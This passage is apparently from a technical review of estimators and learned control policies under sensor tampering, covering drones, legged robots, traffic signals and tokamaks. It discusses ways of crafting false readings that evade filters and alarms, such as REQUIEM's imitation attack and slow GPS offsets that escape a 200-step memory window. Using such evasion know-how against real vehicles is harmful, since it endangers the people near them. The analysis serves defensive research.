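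An untrained estimator produces meaningless output, so the researchers gave the policy true states at first and gradually replaced them with estimates. They also ended any training run in which the estimated orientation was more than 45 degrees wrong, to discourage actions that made the estimator lose track of the object. On the real hand, the jointly trained policy turned the cube to a median of nine goals in a row over ten trials. In simulation, the median was ten for this policy and one for the policy with an estimator added later.

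*Deep Learning for Wireless Networked Systems* (2022) describes a similar problem in control over a wireless network. An estimator trained on random control inputs learned only part of the plant's behaviour, and training it jointly with the controller doubled control performance in one scenario.

Adding errors of a realistic size to the simulator's true states takes less computation than running the estimator throughout training. That size can come from a Kalman filter's covariance, and *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) uses the covariance of a legged robot's filter when training the policy in simulation. However, the covariance of a single estimate does not show how long errors last. In the a = 1 example, about 90% of each error remains at the next step. Errors drawn independently at each step would largely cancel out in the plant's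 motion, unlike real errors.

### Joint training on a legged robot

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, compared joint training of the estimator and policy with a separate Kalman filter on the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. Their estimator network runs a hundred times a second, using joint and inertial measurements to estimate the body's velocity, each foot's height and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. The policy receives these estimates alongside the measurements. In simulation, the estimator learns to match the true values while the policy learns through reinforcement learning.

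Ji and colleagues compared training the policy and estimator together with training the policy on true states and the estimator afterwards. In simulation, joint training reduced the error in following a requested forward speed from 0.136 to 0.111 metres per second, and the estimator's error in forward speed from 0.060 to 0.024. The researchers suspect that the jointly trained policy learns to avoid states where the estimator is unreliable, as the robot hand's policy did.

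The next table compares three policies on the real robot. One trained on the simulator's true velocity and received a Kalman filter's estimate on the robot, one had no velocity estimate in simulation or on the robot, and one trained together with the estimator network. All figures are in metres per second.

| Measure | Kalman filter added later | No estimator | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed error, normal ground | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.239 |
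| Sideways speed error, normal ground | 0.203 | 0.233 | 0.172 |
| Forward speed error, slippery plate | 0.326 | 0.289 | 0.287 |
| Sideways speed error, slippery plate | 0.285 | 0.262 | 0.218 |
| Top speed, normal ground | 2.18 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| Top speed, slippery plate | 2.19 | 3.14 | 3.25 |

When both estimators ran at once on robots controlled by jointly trained policies, the Kalman filter had the smaller velocity error in six of eight comparisons. Training a policy with its estimator's particular errors may therefore matter more than the size of those errors. The top speeds also suggest that using an estimator the policy has not trained with can be worse than using none.

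The comparison is not entirely fair to the Kalman filter, which needs as input which feet are on the ground. Because the learned gait was irregular, the researchers inferred this from a simple threshold on the knee's position error. The policy with the Kalman filter also lacked the foot-height and contact estimates, although in simulation, removing either of these from the jointly trained system hardly changed the reward.

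Ji and colleagues did not test attacks, but their training included many foot slips. A slip has a similar effect to a false reading because the leg's motion then implies the wrong body speed. Unlike slips, though, an attacker's perturbations can be timed to do the most harm.

### What to give the policy

If the policy receives only the estimate, an attacker can influence it only through the filter, which suppresses fast perturbations but lets slow ones through. Training on estimates may still weaken this protection indirectly. For example, a policy may learn to react more strongly to compensate for the filter's lag, which also makes it react more strongly to a false estimate.

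Adding the filter's uncertainty to the policy's input often makes little difference. For a linear plant with constant noise settings, the covariance P soon becomes constant, and a policy cannot learn anything from a constant input. P becomes useful when readings drop out or their noise level changes, but it does not reveal tampering. A learned estimator can compute its uncertainty from the readings, but an attacker may then be able to make a false estimate look certain.

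Adding the innovation gives the policy a way around the filter. In the one-state case, the raw reading is

```
z = x̂ + (1 − K) r
```

so the policy can reconstruct it exactly. A policy with memory doesn't even need the innovation. If it also has a record of its past actions, it can work out the reading from two successive estimates. Training might encourage this when a fast response earns more reward, and the policy would then respond to false readings as if there were no filter.

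The policy can also receive the raw reading. The next table shows how much of a perturbation reaches a linear policy's action when the filter has a = 1.

| Input to the policy | One false reading | Perturbation that changes sign every step | Constant perturbation, in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 0.095 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Estimate and reading, equally weighted | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
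| Reading only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network that receives both the estimate and the raw reading could learn to compare them and give the reading less weight when they differ. It is unlikely to learn this unless its training includes false readings.

*State-augmented deep reinforcement learning for active flow control around an elliptical cylinder* shows why designers combine raw readings with estimates. Jia and Xu simulated fluid flowing past a very thin elliptical cylinder, with a policy that adjusts two small jets to reduce drag. With one set of pressure readings per control cycle, the policy reduced drag by 15.1%. With 25 sets per cycle, the reduction was 24.3%. Adding Kalman-filtered values to those 25 sets raised it to 32.2% and stopped the regular shedding of vortices behind the cylinder. With 25 sets per cycle from a denser layout of pressure probes, the reduction was only 21.4%.

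Jia and Xu suggest that the filtered values helped because they were less noisy. However, the experiment did not add sensor noise to the simulated readings, so it doesn't measure how well the filter removes noise. The filter uses only readings from the same probes, so it may have helped by carrying over information from earlier control cycles. The experiment also didn't tamper with the readings, so the extra drag reduction is not evidence that the filter protects against attacks.

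### Whether memory makes a filter unnecessary

A policy with memory learns to filter only if filtering improves its reward during training. If a simulator provides every state variable without noise, the latest observation is enough, and averaging it with earlier ones doesn't increase reward. This fits the earlier result that using an LSTM added little robustness to attacks until it was trained alongside an adversary. Zhang and colleagues report that combining this training with a penalty on sensitivity to small input changes gave state-of-the-art robustness.

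Even when training includes random noise, a general-purpose memory may not learn to remove it. In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of memory on nine simulated control tasks with noisy observations. Of the additions they tried to a simple linear memory, only the Kalman filter's correction step significantly improved the average result. Three popular designs (a GRU, a transformer and a newer network called Mamba) failed in some tasks, barely matching a policy without memory. The ranking varied between tasks, and at higher noise levels the linear memory without the correction did best on a walking robot.

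The built-in filter is less protective than an ordinary Kalman filter. The network learns what the filter's state represents, so the state need not correspond to any physical quantity. The network also calculates the noise variance R from its inputs at every step, so false readings can change the gain. The current observation also goes directly to the policy, bypassing the filter. Luis and colleagues tried passing the filter's covariance to the policy, but got their best overall results without it. The noise in their control tasks was random, and the one episode they describe as "adversarial", in a separate guessing task, is a misleading run of random numbers rather than an attack.

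*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) compares policies with and without memory on a real humanoid robot that learned to push a ball into a goal. All the policies received features based on the robot's Kalman filters. In a test with five ball positions and a four-minute limit, the policy without memory scored no goals, a policy with a GRU scored 80% of them, and one with a learned belief about the state scored all of them. The learned belief includes an innovation and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and a new sighting of the ball corrects the belief.

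This result mainly concerns missing readings. Whenever the ball was out of view, the system replaced its estimated position with a placeholder value, so the policy without memory lost the filter's prediction just when it was needed. The test was also small, with only five goals. In simulation, with five training runs per method, the policy using the belief learned faster than the one using the GRU (79% success against 64% after 20,000 steps), but their success rates were similar after 100,000 steps.

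### A teacher that is told about the attack

Training can also include attacks directly, as Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, did for a simulated quadcopter. Their method uses two networks, a teacher encoder and a student encoder:

1. The teacher encoder receives the drone's reported position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. The simulator also tells it which sensor is under attack, which quantities are false, how large the bias is and how long it lasts.
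2. The teacher compresses all this into 20 latent variables, each with a mean and a variance. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on these latent variables alone.
3. The student encoder, an LSTM network, receives the reported states from the past 200 steps, with no information about the attack. It learns to reproduce the teacher's latent variables, the actions the policy would take from them and the type of attack.
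4. In use, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays unchanged.

The policy receives no raw readings. Dash and colleagues argue that giving it raw observations alongside the latent variables would weaken the benefit of a robust representation.

The evaluation compared ARMOR with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a policy alongside an adversary, and with a hybrid controller that switches between a learned policy and a conventional one. The table shows how often the drone ended its mission within 5 metres of the goal.

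| Sensor attacked | Type of bias | ARMOR | Adversarial training | Hybrid controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Drift, 1 to 20 m | 87% | 82% | 40% |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation, 1 to 90° | 83% | 78% | 32% |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation, 0.5 to 1 m/s² | 83% | 80% | 30% |
| Magnetometer | Random, 10 to 90° | 94% | 92% | 62% |
| Optical flow | Random, 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | 90% | 83% | 46% |

Dash and colleagues report averages of 88% for ARMOR and 83% for adversarial training. ARMOR scored higher in every row of the table, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the drone did not crash with either method. ARMOR needed about half as many training steps as adversarial training to reach a similar reward under attack, and its encoders did not lower the reward when there was no attack.

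The gap between ARMOR and adversarial training was larger when a GPS bias grew slowly, either continuously or in small increments. ARMOR succeeded in 80.7% of these missions without a crash, while adversarial training succeeded in 63.2% and crashed in 18.4%. Slow biases were still harder for ARMOR than the ordinary GPS attack, as they are for a Kalman filter. ARMOR's average position error rose from 0.1 metres under the ordinary attack to 3.2 metres under slow biases.

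A further test trained each method on attacks against one sensor and then attacked others.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | Adversarial training: success | Adversarial training: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
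| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

This is the strongest evidence for ARMOR's approach, although ARMOR failed in almost half of the missions with an unfamiliar attack on two sensors. None of the comparisons separates the teacher's contribution from that of the 200-step memory. Doing so would require training a policy with the same memory directly on the same attacks.

All the attacks followed set patterns of drift, oscillation or random bias, and no attacker searched for the readings that would mislead the student most. Such a search could adjust many values, because an attacker who controls the GPS for the whole window can choose 600 of the student's 2,400 input values (three coordinates at each of 200 steps).

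An attacker could also exploit the window's 200-step length by introducing a GPS offset slowly and then holding it constant. The student can detect the offset as it begins or grows, because the change in reported position then does not match the reported velocity. But a quadcopter flies in much the same way wherever it is, so a constant offset does not contradict its other measurements. Once the offset has been constant for 200 steps, the window contains no sign of it. The longest attacks in the study lasted 60 seconds, which is longer than the window at any control rate above about three steps per second.

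ARMOR's policy also trains on the teacher's output and then acts on the student's, so it cannot learn to avoid situations in which the student is unreliable. This arrangement resembles retraining an estimator for a finished policy, which on the robot hand worked better than adding the estimator afterwards but not as well as training both together.

### An observer trained against an adversary

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang kept the policy fixed and trained the observer, a memoryless neural network, against an adversary that learned at the same time. Such an adversary is closer to an aware attacker than ARMOR's fixed patterns are.

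The experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole. The policy received the cart's position and speed, the pole's angular velocity, and the sine and cosine of its angle. The adversary could change only the sine. Gupta and Yang limited the change to two, four or eight times the sine's normal standard deviation of 0.0079, or roughly 0.9, 1.8 or 3.6 degrees of lean. The reward depended on how upright the pole stayed, with a maximum of 80 per episode.

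Without an observer, an adversary with the smallest perturbation budget learned to topple the pole after about 1,900 episodes. The observer learned to reverse most of the tampering when the budget was small, returning the reward to nearly 80, but it failed against large perturbations. Because the observer was trained only on the reward, its output had to lead the policy to good actions but did not have to match the true state. An engineer could not safely use it for other purposes, such as residual detection.

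Gupta and Yang prove that if the networks can approximate every possible strategy to within ε in reward, some pair of networks is close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain more than 3ε by changing its strategy. (Here ε measures reward, not the perturbation budget.) The proof does not show that training will find such a pair. The published results are learning curves, which jump suddenly when one side finds a good response to the other. A stricter test would be to freeze the observer and train a new adversary against it from scratch.

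The observer also had an unusually easy way to check the false reading, because the squares of the sine and cosine always add up to 1. An accurate cosine therefore reveals how far the pole is leaning, but not in which direction. With the largest budget, the attacker can reverse the apparent direction of any lean up to 0.063 radians, almost a third of the 0.2 radians at which the episode ends. This may be why the observer failed.

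This check would be much weaker on hardware. When the pole is upright, an error of 0.001 in the cosine corresponds to a lean of 0.045 radians, nearly three times the smallest budget. Software also often calculates the sine and cosine from a single angle sensor, so an attacker who falsifies that sensor changes both together and they remain consistent.

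## Tests on flight controllers, traffic signals and other hardware

Real plants have noise, delays and missing data that a simulator may leave out, so testing a defence on hardware is a harder test of how it handles ordinary operation. Such a test provides evidence about attack resistance only if someone tampered with the readings. Only one of the hardware tests described here used false readings designed to mislead an estimator. It used a small indoor drone whose controller was not a learned policy.

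### Misleading a drone's estimator by imitating it

PX4, an open-source flight controller for drones, estimates the drone's state with an extended Kalman filter, checks the innovations with a chi-squared detector and steers with conventional control loops. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could mislead this filter without knowing how it works. Their framework, REQUIEM, trains one neural network to imitate the filter from recordings of its inputs and outputs. It then trains a second network to produce false readings that mislead the imitation, and these also mislead the real filter. Kim and colleagues argue that safety-critical estimators are especially easy to imitate because their designers make them respond smoothly and predictably so that engineers can analyse and certify them.

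For a linear plant, the theorems on stealthy attacks require an attacker to know only F and H. REQUIEM requires neither, but the attacker must be able to record a copy of the system beforehand, observe the filter's inputs during the flight, and replace one sensor's values before the filter uses them. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the filter and has no administrator rights. They do not consider attacks on the sensors themselves, such as false satellite signals.

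In simulation, the attacker changed the north position and north velocity reported by the satellite receiver. The drone circled, flew a triangle or hovered, ten times for each attack. Kim and colleagues used PX4's own alarm and a stricter one, whose limits they set from the middle 95% of innovations in normal flight. The table shows the largest average deviation, in metres, that each attack reached before an alarm.

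| Attack | Alarm | Circle | Triangle | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 m position offset | PX4 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Random position offset | PX4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| REQUIEM, suppressing corrections | PX4 | 110.6 | 3.6 | 50.6 |
| REQUIEM, suppressing corrections | Stricter | 77.1* | 3.6 | 17.7* |
| REQUIEM, pushing in a chosen direction | PX4 | 23.8 | 11.1 | 289.3 |
| REQUIEM, pushing in a chosen direction | Stricter | 23.8 | 11.1 | 9.5* |

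\* The alarm sounded later in at least one of the ten flights.

The first two rows agree with the linear analysis. The filter let a constant offset through almost in full and reduced a random one to about a third of a metre. A constant false velocity of 1 metre per second moved the drone by about 2.7 metres in all three flights, probably because the true position readings then stopped the error from growing further.

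PX4's alarm, at its default setting, did not go off during any attack, even the crudest, so evading it proves little. The stricter alarm caught all the simple attacks, most of them immediately. But REQUIEM and the simple attacks did not have equal perturbation budgets. The simple attacks changed the readings by at most 1 metre or 1 metre per second, while REQUIEM had to falsify the position by about 24 metres to hide a 24-metre deviation. Its advantage therefore comes largely from being limited only by the alarm, as in the earlier drift example.

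The stricter alarm might also have exposed REQUIEM if the experimenters had used it to check whether too few innovations fell outside its limits. At least 5% of normal innovations do, but none did in the circling flights with a chosen direction. That absence is suspicious, as it is in a zero-alarm attack. Kim and colleagues did not test a detector for innovations that are too small, and an attacker who knew of one could add some noise to try to avoid it.

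The real flights took place in an indoor netted arena, where satellite signals are weak, so a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position ten times a second, accurate to about a centimetre. Kim and colleagues trained the attack on about an hour of recorded flights and used it while the drone hovered or flew a triangle with 1-metre sides. Both times the drone drifted about 1 metre north, and the experimenters cut the motors before it reached the net. In the triangle flight, the filter's estimate stayed close to the planned path. The paper gives no success rate or alarm scores for these flights, so the evidence that the attack goes undetected comes mainly from the simulations.

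The flights show that false readings from a learned attack can corrupt the estimate of a real filter running on the drone's own small processor with real sensor noise. The experimenters ran the attack code inside the estimator's own software module, so the flights do not show that an outsider could gain access. An attacker with that much access might have easier ways to bring a drone down. A drone controlled by a learned policy acting on the same estimate would probably have drifted too.

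Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on SAVIOR, a detector with its own extended Kalman filter. The attack added up to 2.5 metres of error while the innovations stayed below a threshold. But SAVIOR's software was written for a discontinued drone and was unstable on the current version of PX4, where it raised alarms even during normal take-off. They also replaced SAVIOR's cumulative test with a simple threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a working copy of SAVIOR would perform.

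They suggest several defences but test none of them:

- **Overlapping sensors** would force the attacker to keep several false signals consistent. REQUIEM changed only one sensor.
- **Protecting the data** on its way from the sensors to the filter would block the access the attack needs. Authenticated messages, which Jovanov and Pajic studied, are one way to do this, but they would not stop code running inside the estimator.
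- **Randomising the estimator** would make it harder to imitate. Kim and colleagues doubt that this would work well for vehicles, whose motion has to follow known physics.

They expect that a detector based only on a model of the vehicle's motion would not be enough. The attack still worked in a steady wind of 4 metres per second, which had not been part of its training. The drone drifted into the wind because its controller kept compensating for the wind while the false readings hid the resulting movement.

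### A recovery layer for traffic signals

At a road junction, sensors count the moving and waiting vehicles in each lane, and the policy chooses which movements get a green light. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a diffusion model between the sensors and the policy. The model works like the diffusion defences tested on video games, but restores vehicle counts instead of images. It also uses the four preceding states and the last signal phase. If a sensor fails, the model keeps the working channels and fills in the missing ones.

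Traffic differs between cities, so Li and colleagues train the model on recordings from several cities and then adapt it to a new city with 50 to 100 samples. They argue that a Kalman filter would need a separately calibrated model for each city, but they did not test such a filter.

The layer activates only after a separate detector flags the readings as unreliable. The main experiments omit the detector and apply the recovery model to every attacked observation, which is equivalent to perfect detection. An attack that evaded the detector would not trigger the recovery model.

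The simulations used seven sets of traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Some attacks added random noise. Others were policy-aware, choosing the false readings that changed the policy's action most or led to the lowest predicted reward. These attackers could query the policy but not see its parameters. They did not account for the recovery model, so they were unaware attackers.

Li and colleagues report that average travel time fell by 6.77% under these attacks, apparently compared with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion defence, rather than with an undefended policy. Their largest quoted gain, 26.18%, matches a fall from 388 seconds with RobustLight to 286 with MDRC. Travel time in that case was 521 seconds with the undefended policy. The next table shows the two comparisons separately. Its figures are averages of the published results for two learned policies on the five Jinan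 and Hangzhou datasets, leaving out one RobustLight figure that is clearly a misprint.

| Attack | Reduction compared with no defence | Reduction compared with RobustLight |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 29% | 10% |
| Policy-aware | 28% | 1% |

Recovery helped these policies a great deal, but against policy-aware attacks it was hardly better than the older method. MDRC had the longer travel time in 22 of the 39 comparisons. The tables omit travel times without an attack, so readers cannot calculate what share of the damage the layer repaired.

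Li and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule called Advanced-MaxPressure under random noise. Recovery shortened its travel times by only about 1%, because the noise had harmed it less. Under noise, the undefended rule averaged 316 seconds, compared with 324 for each of the two learned policies with recovery. For a city worried only about noisy sensors, changing the controller might work as well as adding an estimator. Li and colleagues did not run the policy-aware attacks on the rule, so its resistance to deliberately chosen perturbations is unknown.

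When sensors failed, MDRC reduced travel time by an average of 12.75% compared with RobustLight. The largest reduction was 52%, on a Hangzhou dataset with half of the sensor data missing. However, a signal on a fixed timer needs no sensors, and with half the data missing, the controllers with recovery beat it in only 9 of 15 cases. In the worst case, on a Jinan dataset, travel time was 912 seconds with recovery and 369 with the timer. A timer is therefore a serious alternative after an alarm. But under noise and policy-aware attacks, the controllers with recovery always beat the timer.

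A further experiment examined missed alarms, again with half of the data missing:

| Share of failed channels detected | Travel time, Jinan | Travel time, Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 704 s | 667 s |
| 60% | 485 s | 602 s |
| 80% | 386 s | 547 s |

The Hangzhou figures are for a model trained only in Jinan. The layer still helps when the detector misses some channels, but each miss reduces the benefit. Li and colleagues did not test false alarms, which would make the model overwrite correct readings.

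A recovery model from another city can also worsen performance. Under a policy-aware attack in Hangzhou, one learned policy had a travel time of 752 seconds without a defence, 861 with an unadapted model and 719 after the model was adapted to the city. On one New York dataset with missing sensors, the unadapted model did worse than RobustLight. Li and colleagues suspect that the controller, which shares information between junctions, spread local errors across the network.

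They also prove a bound on the recovery error, but it limits only the distance between the probability distributions of the recovered and true states. A model could satisfy this bound by producing realistic queues, yet still give the policy the wrong vehicle counts at a given moment during an attack.

Two tests used real equipment. In the first, Li and colleagues took an hour of readings from twelve detector channels at a real junction, hid half of the channels and had the model reconstruct them. The reconstruction was closer to the true readings than the incomplete input was, but that is an easy standard to beat. Repeating each channel's last known value would have been a more informative comparison. The test did not use the reconstructed readings to control any signals.

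In the second test, four roadside radars sent data to a server, which recommended signal phases to a commercial signal controller. The system ran for 9.16 hours and 32,389 cycles. It produced a decision in 99.79% of cycles and never recommended a phase outside the permitted plan. Li and colleagues separately timed the existing control path at about 10 milliseconds and the recovery model at about 28, for a total of about 38 milliseconds per one-second interval. In simulation, missing sensors and policy-aware attacks raised the method's running time to between 73 and 162 milliseconds, which would still fit easily within the interval.

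This run shows that the layer is fast enough and that the parts work together. It is not evidence of security, because Li and colleagues report no attack during the run, and a layer that passed every false reading straight to the policy would have scored just as well. The only safeguard the run exercised was the check on permitted phases, which limits what a misled policy can do but does not stop it from choosing a permitted phase that causes a queue.

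### What learned controllers on real plants receive

Learned policies have controlled physical systems much more demanding than a road junction. Their designers chose between raw readings and estimates mainly based on speed, simplicity and ease of simulation, and none of the papers below gives protection against attack as a reason.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so conventional control systems calculate it by equilibrium reconstruction, which looks for the plasma state that obeys the physical force balance and best fits the magnetic measurements. A reconstruction code is therefore an estimator, though it fits each set of measurements and doesn't work like a Kalman filter.

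Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did not use a state estimator in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. Their policy controlled the 19 coils of the TCV tokamak in Switzerland 10,000 times a second. It received 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 19 of the coil currents, along with the targets. TCV's electronics passed these readings through a low-pass filter before they reached the policy. In simulation, they represented that stage by a delay and random noise, so the policy trained on inputs like those it would receive.

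For simplicity, the researchers replaced a set of nested controllers with one small network, which learned to infer what it needed about the plasma without a separate reconstruction. They used reconstruction only to prepare the simulations and to check the results after each experiment. The network had to finish each calculation within 50 microseconds. In a test of basic control, the plasma's boundary was an average of 0.75 centimetres from its target.

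Speed matters on this plant because some plasma shapes are very unstable. The policy stabilised one in which vertical errors grew at more than 1.4 kHz. At that rate, an error grows 4-fold in 1 millisecond and 16-fold in 2. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, say reconstruction codes take 1 to 2 milliseconds per step. At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the conventional system avoids that delay by controlling vertical position in a separate, faster loop that works directly from the magnetic probes.

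The TCV policy has little protection against tampering. It has no memory, so it cannot compare a reading with earlier ones, and the low-pass filter does not remove a constant bias. Its 91 measurements overlap heavily because they all come from the same plasma and coils, which could help if an attacker controlled only a few. However, the policy's output does not show whether the measurements agree. A reconstruction shows how far they are from its best fit, so an operator could run one alongside the policy as an alarm without delaying the control loop.

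Tracey, Michi and colleagues built on this work in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). They improved accuracy, reduced the steady-state error in some quantities, shortened training and confirmed the results on TCV. Subbotin and colleagues then trained policies for DIII-D, again on noisy readings from probes, flux loops and coils. The team wanted to avoid the reconstruction step and the need to retune controllers for each plasma shape, so each policy replaced both the real-time reconstruction and the controllers that depended on it. Each policy chose an action every 0.25 milliseconds.

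The DIII-D experiments also show that a policy can fail on readings that nobody has tampered with. When the heating power was higher than in its reference case, one of the first policies kept the plasma centred but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. Later policies, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres. The random noise in training had standard deviations taken from measured signals, so it prepared the policies for ordinary sensor errors, not for errors chosen by an attacker.

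A recent controller at TCV, described in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), uses estimates again. Its network receives the desired plasma shape and a real-time reconstruction of the plasma's internal properties, and calculates target currents for the coils. It learned by imitating a numerical solver, not by reinforcement learning. Classical controllers then drive the coils towards those currents and hold the plasma's position. Wang and colleagues wanted this separation to keep the usual machine protections in place, because they consider protection a concern when a learned policy drives the coils directly. The separation also limits the effect a false estimate can have through the network, although an attacker could still falsify the readings that the classical controllers use.

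*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone with a state estimator between its sensors and its learned policy. Using only its own camera and inertial sensor, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a course of seven gates. One component estimates the drone's motion from these sensors, but its position estimate drifts at high speed. A neural network detects the gates, whose locations are known, and a Kalman filter uses the detections to estimate the drift and subtract it. The policy receives the corrected position, the velocity and orientation, the location of the next gate and its own last action.

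Part of the reason is that a camera image contains far more numbers than a few dozen magnetic readings. A tokamak simulator can calculate each magnetic sensor's reading, so a policy can train directly on simulated readings. Realistic images from a drone at racing speed are much harder to simulate. Swift's policy could train without images because it needed only simulated state estimates with realistic errors.

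Kaufmann and colleagues measured those errors over about 50 seconds of real flight, using a motion-capture system to record the drone's true position. They fitted a statistical model to the difference between the estimate and the truth, then continued training the policy with errors drawn from that model. The simulated errors persist from one moment to the next, as real ones do. They also rewarded the drone for keeping the next gate in view, because this makes its position estimate more accurate.

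A simulation experiment shows how much this training mattered. With perfect state information and a simple flight model, every method finished the course. When the experimenters replaced the true state with realistic estimates, only Swift's policy finished. A policy trained on true states, a policy trained with generic random variation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path all failed to complete a single lap. When these other methods were also given the measured error model, they got further but did not finish reliably. This is strong evidence, on a fast and unstable system, that adding an estimator to a policy that never trained with one can be dangerous even without an attacker.

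Swift's error model came from flights in which nobody interfered with the sensors, so the result is not evidence about tampering. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if a change in lighting alters how the course looks, and an attacker could aim for errors far outside the model. Swift would be a good platform for testing such attacks, since the motion-capture system can measure the true path while software falsifies the gate detections before they reach the Kalman filter. Researchers could use the same flights to compare the fine-tuned policy with one trained on true states, provided the attacker searches for the worst false detections against each policy separately.
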